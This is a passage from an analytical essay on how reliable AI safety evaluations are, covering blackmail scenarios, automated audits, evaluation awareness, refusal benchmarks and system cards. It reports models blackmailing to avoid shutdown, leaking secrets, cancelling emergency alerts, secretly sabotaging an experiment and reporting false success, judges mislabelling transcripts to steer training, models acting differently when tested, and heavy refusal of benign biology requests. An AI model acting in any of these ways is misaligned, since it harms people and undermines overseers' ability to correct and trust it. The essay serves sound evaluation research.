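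A model that refuses everything would do well on both tests, so a general habit of refusing could explain the link. But after controlling for knowledge, AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation (−0.01) with refusing the harmless requests in XSTest. With only 17 models, this is weak evidence against that explanation.

A simpler explanation for the agreement is that both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The agreement suggests that AgentHarm measures something real about that behaviour, even though it gives credit for failed attempts. The agreement gives no reason to expect that a model with a good AgentHarm score will ignore hidden instructions or avoid blackmail, and the audit found no clear sign that it would.

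## Blackmail scenarios and automated audits

The best-known test of whether a model will blackmail someone comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The model plays Alex, an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. It learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and plans to shut it down and replace it later that day. The test measures how often the model uses the affair as leverage to stop the shutdown.

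The emails also rule out the obvious alternatives. They imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board cannot be reached, and that anyone who took over from Kyle would decide the same way. Anthropic removed these options so that misbehaviour would mostly take one form that is easy to count.

The researchers varied two pressures on the model: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between its goals and the company's. In most versions with a conflict, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) tells it to serve American interests, but the company is turning towards a global outlook. In another scenario, a company that claims to share the model's goals asks it for a military contractor's confidential blueprints. In a third, which Anthropic calls "extremely contrived", the executive is trapped in a server room where the heat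 and lack of oxygen will kill him, and the model can cancel the alert to the emergency services.

The experiment tested sixteen models, with 100 samples per condition. Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the transcripts, supplemented by fixed text-matching rules. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Espionage, conflict only | Lethal action, threat and conflict |
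|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% | – |

The results for the lethal scenario exclude six models that sometimes cancelled the alert even without a motive, which suggests that they misunderstood the scenario. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one sample from Llama 4 Maverick.

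### One prompt, 100 samples

The formula from the worked example gives the first column a discrimination of about 0.99 across all 16 models, so hardly any of the spread between models comes from sampling luck. But all 100 samples come from one prompt, so they don't show how much the rate would change with a different prompt.

Other results suggest it would change a lot. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of samples with a goal conflict and in none without one. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 0% to 12% after a small addition to the prompt. In the espionage scenario, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, with no threat of replacement. The model leaked the blueprints in 2% of samples when its goal was to put ethical principles first, 26% when the goal was safe and responsible AI, and 84% when the goal was individual autonomy. The eight rates have a standard deviation of about 29 points,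 whereas the standard error of a single rate from 100 samples is at most 5 points.

Instructions also reduced harmful behavior, though less than one might hope. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate under both pressures fell from 96% to 37%, and its espionage rate fell from 96% to 75%.

Some of the ranking carries over between conditions. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation is 0.82 between the two blackmail columns and 0.57 between the first blackmail column and espionage. Even if the models were unrelated, the lower figure would be compatible with a true value from about 0.10 to 0.83, and the uncertainty is probably greater because seven of the models are Anthropic's own.

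The ranking may also favour other companies' models, because Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often and did not do the same for those models. The scenarios may also exaggerate misbehaviour by every model, because they place a shutdown notice close to a compromising secret, which a model may treat as something it is supposed to use. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments and did not expect it to be common.

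### Running the same scenarios again

*Agentic Misalignment* came with public code, so others could rerun it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method for ethical reasoning, used its blackmail and espionage scenarios to test whether the method reduced harm. Every model refused the espionage request with or without the method. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused, apart from some hedged or cut-off replies that read like unfinished refusals. Because the rate of harm was already zero without the method, the scenarios could not show a reduction. The study concludes that a real test would need harder scenarios that are less widely known.

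Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Newer models may behave better, but they may also have been trained on descriptions of the scenarios, which were widely reported. A blackmail rate of zero on such well-known scenarios is consistent with either explanation.

The grader can distort results on scenarios where models still score differently. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compared differently trained versions of Qwen3-32B on the lethal scenario and on one about exfiltration, or moving data out without permission. It found that an earlier grader, based on GPT-4.1, had flagged the lethal action about twice as often as it should have, and that the excess varied between the Qwen versions.

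A grader that overstates the rate of lethal actions more for one version than for another can change their ranking. Suppose two versions take the lethal action in 10% and 12% of runs, and the grader inflates the first rate by a factor of 2.5 and the second by 1.5. Their scores are then 25% and 18%, so the safer version looks worse.

Results also depend on the session in which a model is measured. In one comparison, de la Fuente and Conmy saw a gap of 0.083 shrink to 0.002 when they measured both versions in the same session. They probably could not have detected the problem from an ordinary error bar. If the gap was in the average of the two scenarios, with 300 samples for each, its standard error was at most 0.029, so 0.083 would have passed a conventional significance test. They now measure models in the same session where they can. Otherwise they rerun the original Qwen3-32B with each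 batch for reference, since its rate on the lethal scenario has varied between about 0.40 and 0.46.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates two measures of this awareness. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or output, and prompted awareness is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked.

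Anthropic measured the link with behaviour by adding a notice to the blackmail scenario. The notice told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and should first deliberate over which. In 500 samples, these were the results:

| What the model concluded | Share of samples | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
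| No conclusion | 13.8% | – |

The groups contain about 107 and 324 samples, so chance can't explain a gap of almost 49 points. But nobody assigned the samples to the groups. Reasoning that already favors blackmail might include the claim that the scenario is real, in which case the claim would not be the cause of the blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

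The notice, which raised the possibility of a test, cut the overall blackmail rate by more than 50 percentage points, from at least 86% to between 16% and 30%. The range is calculated from the shares in the table and depends on what happened in the samples with no conclusion. The drop is firmer evidence than the comparison between groups because the researchers controlled whether the notice appeared. Part of the drop could still come from the instruction to stop and deliberate rather than the mention of a test.

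Anthropic suggests that the original rates may understate how often models would misbehave in less artificial settings. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) ties misconduct in tests to a tendency to please the people running them. In one experiment, the researchers altered GPT-OSS-20b's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Pushing the activations in directions associated with sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as pushing them in directions associated with scheming. This doesn't prove that models misbehave to please researchers, but it is a reason not to assume that awareness always lowers the rate of misconduct.

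Small differences in a prompt's wording can matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built so that a marker in its output depends on whether it appears to be in a test. A line in the system prompt announcing an evaluation made the marker more common, and a line denying one almost eliminated it. A line saying the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate a deployed model too. The researchers built the effect into this model, so its size doesn't show how large the effect would be in ordinary models.

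Evaluators often look for awareness by searching transcripts for remarks about being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that this can miss a lot. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on pairs of prompts announcing either a real user or an AI evaluator. They then applied it to prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe identified the test more than 70% of the time in each of six models, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the models answered MASK prompts, a judging model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of their responses.

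The 70% figure needs some caution because it comes from the best layer of each model, and at some layers the probe did worse than guessing. MASK prompts also differ from real conversations in topic and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences. It is better established that the probe's score and spoken awareness are only weakly related. Across prompts, their correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction did as well. A transcript with no mention of testing is therefore weak evidence that the model treated the scenario as real. Transcripts that do mention testing are easier to act on. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

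### Petri and the choice of auditor

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and a published scenario can soon become too familiar. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, assigns most of the work to language models:

1. An auditor model receives a description of the behaviour to look for. It invents a scenario and plays every part except the target's, including the user, the tools and the tools' outputs.
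2. The target, which is the model under test, responds over many turns, and the auditor adapts to what it does.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, by default from 1 to 10.

Lynch and colleagues used Petri to look for new failures in 2026 models. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing the approved data with zeros and reporting success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in 1 of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs.

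Twenty runs can establish a difference that large, since the 95% Wilson interval is 34% to 74% for 11 out of 20 and 0% to 16% for 0 out of 20. They may not establish smaller differences, and Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are "not enough to rank models by rate". They had also developed the scenario largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too little data to link the sabotage to mentioning an evaluation.

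*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far such results depend on the auditor. The study paired two auditors with two targets, and a panel of three judges scored 20 audits for each pairing. Higher scores are worse. Reward hacking here means using unintended workarounds on coding tasks that have no proper solution, and sycophancy means supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user.

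| Behaviour | Target | Auditor GPT-5.6 Sol | Auditor Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

Grok 4.5 looks almost free of reward hacking under one auditor and fairly prone to it under the other. The judges were the same, and the 95% intervals, 1.07 to 2.62 and 3.65 to 5.90, don't overlap. On sycophancy, both auditors rank the targets in the same order, but the gap between them is 2.35 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.05 with Grok 4.5. An audit score is a real result, but it depends on the auditor, just as a batter's average against one pitcher depends on the pitcher.

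The auditor's briefing mattered even more. When Slater and colleagues gave the Grok auditor a real codebase as inspiration, the Grok target's reward hacking score fell from 4.78 to 1.32. When they gave the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the score rose to 9.07. Most of that rise seems to have come from a short summary of the benchmark included with the records, since the summary alone raised scores nearly as much. The records had no such effect when paired with another team's description of reward hacking.

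It's unclear which of these scores is closest to the truth. The codebase may have limited the scenarios the auditor came up with, and the low score would then understate what the target will do under pressure. But the target may instead cheat less in realistic settings, which would make the low score the better guide to ordinary use. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before settling on one.

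### How much of a score belongs to the target

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured the influence of all three roles at once. Their tool, SimpleAudit, works much like Petri but uses a fixed list of scenarios, in this case eight about safety and law in Norway. They varied the target, auditor and judge, and calculated for each

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_error)

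where SS_factor is the variation in scores that goes with that factor and SS_error is the variation that none of the three explains. The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These add up to more than 1 because each has its own denominator. In a balanced experiment, they would mean that the target accounts for about 39% of all the variation, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%. The real design was not balanced, so these shares are approximate.

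The target had the largest influence, as it should. Gautam and colleagues expect much of the judge's effect to cancel out in comparisons between two targets. The auditor's effect doesn't cancel in the same way, because the gaps between targets change with the auditor, as they did in the Grok and DeepSeek audits.

Gautam and colleagues also report that scores settle down within ten runs. For standard targets, the average from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average from nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But the nine runs are nine of the same ten. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the gap between the average of k runs and the average of all ten has a standard deviation of

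σ × √(1/k − 1/10)

A typical gap of 8.3 points at k = 1 implies that σ is about 11, assuming a bell curve. The formula then predicts a typical gap of 0.9 at k = 9, exactly as reported, so the overlap explains that figure. The standard error is 11/√10, or about 3.5 points, for a ten-run average and about 4.9 for the difference between two targets. The study uses the tool to compare models that differ by 5 to 20 points. Ten runs are enough for gaps at the upper end of that range but not for the smallest ones.

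### Judges that react to how their labels will serve

A judge's harshness cancels out only if it is the same for every target. Lynch and colleagues found that one judge's verdict depended on what the target had done and on the consequences of the label. They took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked judges whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label for all 18 was "non-compliant".

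In one version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with that label to train the behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt attached the same consequence to the label "compliant", the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal and then argued that an accurate label would teach future models to obey harmful orders.

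Four judges from other companies made the same error in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls. The comparison isn't neutral, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as moral issues. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls. Removing the stated consequence reduced the error rate only to 27.8%.

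### What 1,500 audits are worth

Automated audits are cheap enough to run in large numbers. In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried several ways of removing harmful examples from training data, trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each resulting dataset, and audited the copies with Petri. They ran 1,500 audits per copy, using 100 starting instructions for each of 15 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy.

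Audits of the same failure mode tend to have similar results, so the survey rule for related items applies here too. With 100 audits per failure mode and an assumed correlation of 0.05 within each, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95

and 1,500/5.95 is about 252. Even a correlation too weak to notice in a handful of transcripts would cost five sixths of the sample.

The real loss was greater. When Chen and colleagues allowed for clustering, their intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 to 0.10 within clusters, and to only 140 to 220 independent audits. Every difference from the original GPT-4.1 was then compatible with zero. The copy trained on data from their own filtering method scored 0.09 points worse than the original on the 10-point scale, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.40. The interval still excluded zero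 in one comparison, where this copy scored 0.12 points better than one trained on a random half of the data, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25.

More starting instructions would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.05, audits of 15 failure modes can never give more information than 15/0.05 = 300 independent audits, however many are run. Spreading the same 1,500 audits over 30 failure modes would give as much information as about 435 independent audits.

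A developer who cares about exactly these 15 failure modes, in equal proportions, could use narrower intervals, as with Qiu's fixed mixes of mathematics problems. Neither the wider nor the narrower intervals account for the choice of audit length. Filtering appeared slightly better than leaving the data alone in audits of up to 30 turns, but not in audits of 10 turns. Coverage in the shorter audits was uneven, however.

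### Marks, Ngo and the value of a number to improve

Some researchers want to use audits to measure progress across the whole alignment field. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) observes that people who design model architectures or make AI systems run faster know what they are trying to improve because they have agreed metrics. Alignment researchers mostly lack such metrics, which makes it hard to train newcomers or to see which lines of work are making progress.

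Marks proposes measuring how often an AI agent can find a hidden flaw in a model. Researchers would build test beds, which are models with a known flaw, such as a secret objective, and the agent would audit each one without being told the flaw. Developers of auditing tools would try to raise the agent's success rate. Unlike a blackmail rate, the result can be checked against a correct answer. An AI auditor can also repeat the same audit, which human auditors can't do once they know the answer.

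Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that a numbers-go-up science is an oxymoron. He argues that great advances come from new concepts that the old measures can't assess. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the problems in biology that Darwin's theory would solve. Ngo also sees the confusion Marks complains about as healthy in a young field. He thinks "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because junior researchers should learn to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and a poor metric would mislead them.

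Marks agreed with that last point but argued that it was no objection to this particular metric. A good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem that nobody else can, as physicists did with the atomic bomb. Ngo's argument about unpredictable advances would count against setting any concrete problem in advance, with or without a metric. Marks asked why the success rate of auditing agents in particular would be a bad guide.

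Two other commenters came closer to giving them. Ryan Greenblatt worried that tools that do well on today's test beds might be the wrong ones for the systems that would be most dangerous. Simply provoking current models works well because they are bad at concealing secret aims, but Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on those systems.

Fabien Roger expected most tools to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given test bed, so he thought a rise from 50% to 60% would matter much less than obviously solving a new kind of case. Sampling error is another reason to discount such a rise. If results are all or nothing, repeated audits of one test bed add little, and the sample size is the number of test beds. With 20 of them and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 points, so a rise of 10 points could easily be luck. Test beds also take a long time to build. Marks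 estimated that an early one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, one person would need two and a half to five years to build 20.

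## Safety scores from one model release to the next

Stability is the share of a metric's real variation that comes from lasting differences between players, and measuring it takes at least two seasons of data. Language models have no seasons, so an analyst can either retest the same named model some months later or treat the developer as the player and its successive releases as the seasons.

### The same name, tested again

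In an August 2026 study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested 16 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve a model under a fixed name, on 500 items each. On Do-Not-Answer, which is scored by a trained classifier, the verdict changed on 2.8% of items for a typical endpoint. On TruthfulQA, it changed on 25%. TruthfulQA was scored by a program that measures how closely an answer resembles reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a slight change of wording can turn a pass into a failure.

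Even if a quarter of TruthfulQA's 817 verdicts flipped, the total score might not change much. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the total would typically change by about 14 items (√204), or 1.7 percentage points. The change would be much larger if most flips went the same way.

One endpoint had changed by more than ordinary variation can explain. Its verdicts differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. A typical figure was 25%, but repeated sampling predicted only 2.0% for this endpoint. Either the model behind the name or the way the provider ran it had almost certainly changed. The retest also found two names that probably belonged to one model. Their answers differed on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, slightly less than each name's own answers differed between runs.

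A model may have changed even if its total score has not. Among 8,911 pairs of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 that they could not tell apart with a 40-item test on any of their eight benchmarks. The two models in each pair still received different verdicts on a median of 1,052 of roughly 5,000 items. In 24 of the 41 pairs, both models came from the same company and were often versions or sizes of one model, so a provider could swap one for the other with little effect on the scores.

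A model's behaviour can change for several reasons while its name stays the same. A routing service may send requests to different companies, which run the model on different software. Some also quantize the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Anyone who wants to detect such changes has to keep the old responses, not just the old score.

The same model can also get different scores on the same test. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 61.07% on FinanceAgent, a test of financial analysis, while Vals AI, the company that runs the test, got 55.2% with the same settings. Anthropic later changed the settings for a test of reading scientific figures, and the report on its next model listed Opus 4.5 at 56.6%, up from 54.9%. These are tests of ability, but safety tests run on the same kind of software and can have the same problems.

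### How much the developer matters

If we treat developers as the players, we should first check whether their models differ consistently. The July 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared 33 models from seven developers, each with at least three models. It ranked the models on safety, removed the part of the ranking that general knowledge predicted, and measured how much of the remaining variation was between developers.

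If 33 models were divided into seven arbitrary groups, the groups would still account for an average of 6/32, or 19%, of the variation by chance. The audit therefore used ε², an effect size that corrects for this and averages about zero when the groups don't matter.

| Outcome | ε² | Range when one developer is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.69 |

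Among models with similar knowledge, the developer accounts for roughly a third of the variation in one outcome and more than half in the other. Three models with similar knowledge scores had very different scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks, with o3-mini at 0.99, Grok 4.3 at 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.19.

These figures resemble stability because both compare lasting differences between players (here, developers) with all other variation. But the audit did not put the models in order of release, and it counted a developer's small and large models from the same month as separate observations. The denominator of ε² also still includes variation due to chance. A high ε² therefore means that knowing the developer helps predict a model's score, but it doesn't mean that the developer's next release will score the same as its last.

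Wang and colleagues warn against reading the apparent developer effect as causal or extending it to developers outside the panel. The knowledge score doesn't cover every ability, so differences in capability could explain part of the effect. The relationship between knowledge and safety also varied by developer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's more knowledgeable models tended to avoid blackmail and leaks more often, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.59, while the correlations for Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen were −1.00 and −0.90. Mistral had only four models, and even if the two scores were unrelated, they would rank four models in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order one time in twelve.

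### RefusalBench

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences in how models treat biology requests. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026 they gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times, with the same short system prompt. Three judging models classified most of the responses. One of these judges came from NVIDIA, so a separate pair scored NVIDIA's model.

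The table shows eight of the models. The last column is Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
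| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it tells risky requests from harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished between the two, while Grok 4.20 distinguished them best and had only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

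In a regression that controlled for task and risk level, the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the rest. That figure is an average, and the gap varies widely with the type of prompt. The published rates give an odds ratio of about 5 on benign prompts and 68 on borderline ones.

The uncertainty depends on what counts as an independent observation. Grouping responses by prompt gives a 95% interval of 15 to 30. Grouping them by model gives 5.7 to 78, which Weidener and colleagues consider more appropriate because the comparison is between models. Even that interval may be too narrow, since Anthropic's four models share one service. The regression is also weak evidence about providers in general. Among the other models, refusal rates did not cluster by company, and the strictest model of all came from Moonshot AI. A comparison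 of American and Asian developers found no difference, but it was too small to rule one out.

The high refusal rates on benign prompts may not apply to biology as a whole. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. The questions that cautious models wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects.

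### A filter or the weights

Weidener and colleagues attribute the Anthropic effect to the access path, which is everything between the customer's request and the reply, including any filter that runs before or after the model. Of 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same reason code, "safety policy". They interpret this as a few standard refusals applied to many different prompts. But the study assigns that code automatically whenever a filter blocks a response, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. More direct evidence comes from a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, where every refusal from Anthropic's models arrived as a filter notice.

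They also tried four other system prompts on five models. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. The Anthropic models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt in this experiment, so their rates could vary only on the benign third of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on the benign prompts ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%, a 20-point difference that amounts to 6.7 points overall. The small overall changes would fit a filter that the system prompt barely affects, but they also reflect the lack of variation on the other two thirds of the prompts.

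Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are different models, yet their verdicts differed on only 6 of 703 matched responses (0.9%). In the August retest, the typical endpoint's own verdicts changed more often than that. The two tests used different prompts, and the Opus comparison included many that both models always refused. Still, agreement this close also suggests a shared filter, since it is harder to explain by two sets of weights learning the same behavior.

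Other companies also appear to rely on filters. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals on biology tasks came from the model itself, while the other models it analysed relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, blocks from separate moderation were so common that few of the models' own decisions were left to study.

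The source of a refusal matters for stability because a company can change a filter in an afternoon without releasing a new model, and the refusal rate will then change while the model's name stays the same. None of this shows how the models would behave without the filter. Weidener and colleagues say that finding out would take tests that separate the model's behavior from the filter's.

### Three Opus releases under one protocol

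RefusalBench also tested three successive releases, Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, in the same month with the same prompts, system prompt and judges. Almost nothing changed between the first two. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompt changed in the other direction. Refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100%, so the added refusals of benign prompts lowered J from 0.67 to 0.23.

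With a constant protocol, it is possible to calculate a rough stability figure. The variance across the three Opus releases is 56 for the overall refusal rate, in squared percentage points, and the variance across all 19 models is 1,254. Chance is small enough to ignore here, given how closely the first two releases agree. So

S = 1 − 56/1,254 = 0.96

For benign prompts alone, the two variances are 421 and 769, so

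S = 1 − 421/769 = 0.45

The overall rate looks very stable because rates across the panel range from almost 0% to 95%, and a 16-point rise is small by comparison. On harmless requests, the same release changed the rate by more than 40 points.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the stability of refusal in general. The formula requires an average over many developers, and this calculation assumes that Anthropic's Opus line is typical of them all. It also covers only three releases, and using the sample variance instead changes the results to 0.94 and 0.22. The researchers tested all three models in May 2026, so the series doesn't show what customers experienced when Opus 4.5 came out.

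### Anthropic's system cards

Laboratories publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards include an automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator probes the new model and a judge scores it. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary with values read off a chart, gives Claude Mythos Preview a misaligned behaviour score of about 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better.

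The results for later releases form a ranking. Anthropic described Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, gives that model the best result to date, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for that release, Mythos 5.1 came just below Opus 5 but ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

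This series can't yield a stability figure because variance can't be calculated from a phrase like "slightly behind", and one laboratory's results don't show how developers differ. Exact scores would help only if the test had also stayed the same, and Anthropic revises its safety tests often. For Opus 4.5, it added five languages to its single-response tests and introduced more tests with several turns, and for Opus 4.6 it added harder ones. These revisions make the tests more useful for judging a new model, but they prevent direct comparison of its scores with those of earlier models.

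Changing the judge can distort safety scores as much as changing the questions. Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their three judges for their system-prompt experiment because the originals were unavailable. One replacement gave the label "non-responsive" to 58.1% of the responses it judged, compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two judges, although many of the responses it labelled this way were long technical answers. The researchers noticed this and left the label out of their refusal count.

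Definitions can change as well. The main definition of J in the RefusalBench paper uses the dual-use prompts, but the live leaderboard from Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the benchmark, uses the 15 plainly harmful ones. Nemotron 3 Super has a J of 0.06 by the paper's main definition and 0.89 on the leaderboard. Someone who compared the paper's number with the leaderboard's would see a large improvement in a model that had not changed. The leaderboard also includes a newer Nemotron model scored by a different set of judges.

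Successive models may respond differently to being tested. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. In a June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that its new model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones. If each release recognises tests more readily, audit scores can improve while behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. The trend is uncertain, however. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic's measure showed an increase for that model, while data from Petri suggested a decrease.

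*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the models they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Comparing scores across releases adds the risk that the judge changes along with the model it assesses.

Educational testers link different versions of an exam so that their scores can be compared, and laboratories could do the same by running at least one old model on each new version of a test. Suppose an old model scored 1.8 on last year's audit, where lower is better, and scores 2.1 on this year's. If its weights and the service around it are the same, the extra 0.3 comes from the audit. A new model that scores 1.9 on this year's audit is then probably better than the old one, although its score is worse than the 1.8 published last year. Running several old models would be better than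 running one, because a revised test may be harder for some than for others.

### What a ten-point gain means

Even on an unchanged test, equal gains need not mean equal progress. A win counts the same in April as in September, but how much an improvement adds to a benchmark score depends on which items the designers included. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, of which 60 are disguised as fiction and 40 each use a different disguise. A developer teaches its model to recognize the fiction disguise, and the score rises 60 points. The next release learns to recognize 20 of the other disguises and gains 20 points. Judging by the scores, progress slowed to a third of its former pace, but the second release may have taken more work and learned more.

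The starting score also matters. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the first cuts failures by 20% and the second by about 91%. On the ability scale of item response theory, with identical items, the second gain is about six times as large as the first. If the items are a fair sample of what people ask, though, each gain prevents 100 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. Points are then a good measure of harm prevented, though still not of how much the model has improved. Few safety benchmarks are a fair sample, because designers choose requests to be difficult or to cover every category.

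Audit scores are also ambiguous because they average over severity. A score of 1.4 could mean that 5% of audits were rated 9 and the rest 1, or that 40% were rated 2 and the rest 1. A fall to 1.2 could then mean half as many serious incidents or half as many trivial ones. Readers could tell these apart if laboratories published the share of audits at each rating.

Rankings are safer than differences because they don't change when the scale is stretched, as long as the scores stay in the same order. "Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5" can be sound even if nobody knows how large the gap is. Claims that alignment is improving faster than before, or is halfway to some goal, require a scale on which every point represents the same amount of alignment. Measuring stability also requires such a scale, because stability is a ratio of variances and changes when one part of the scale is stretched.

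## Whether safety scores predict conduct outside the test

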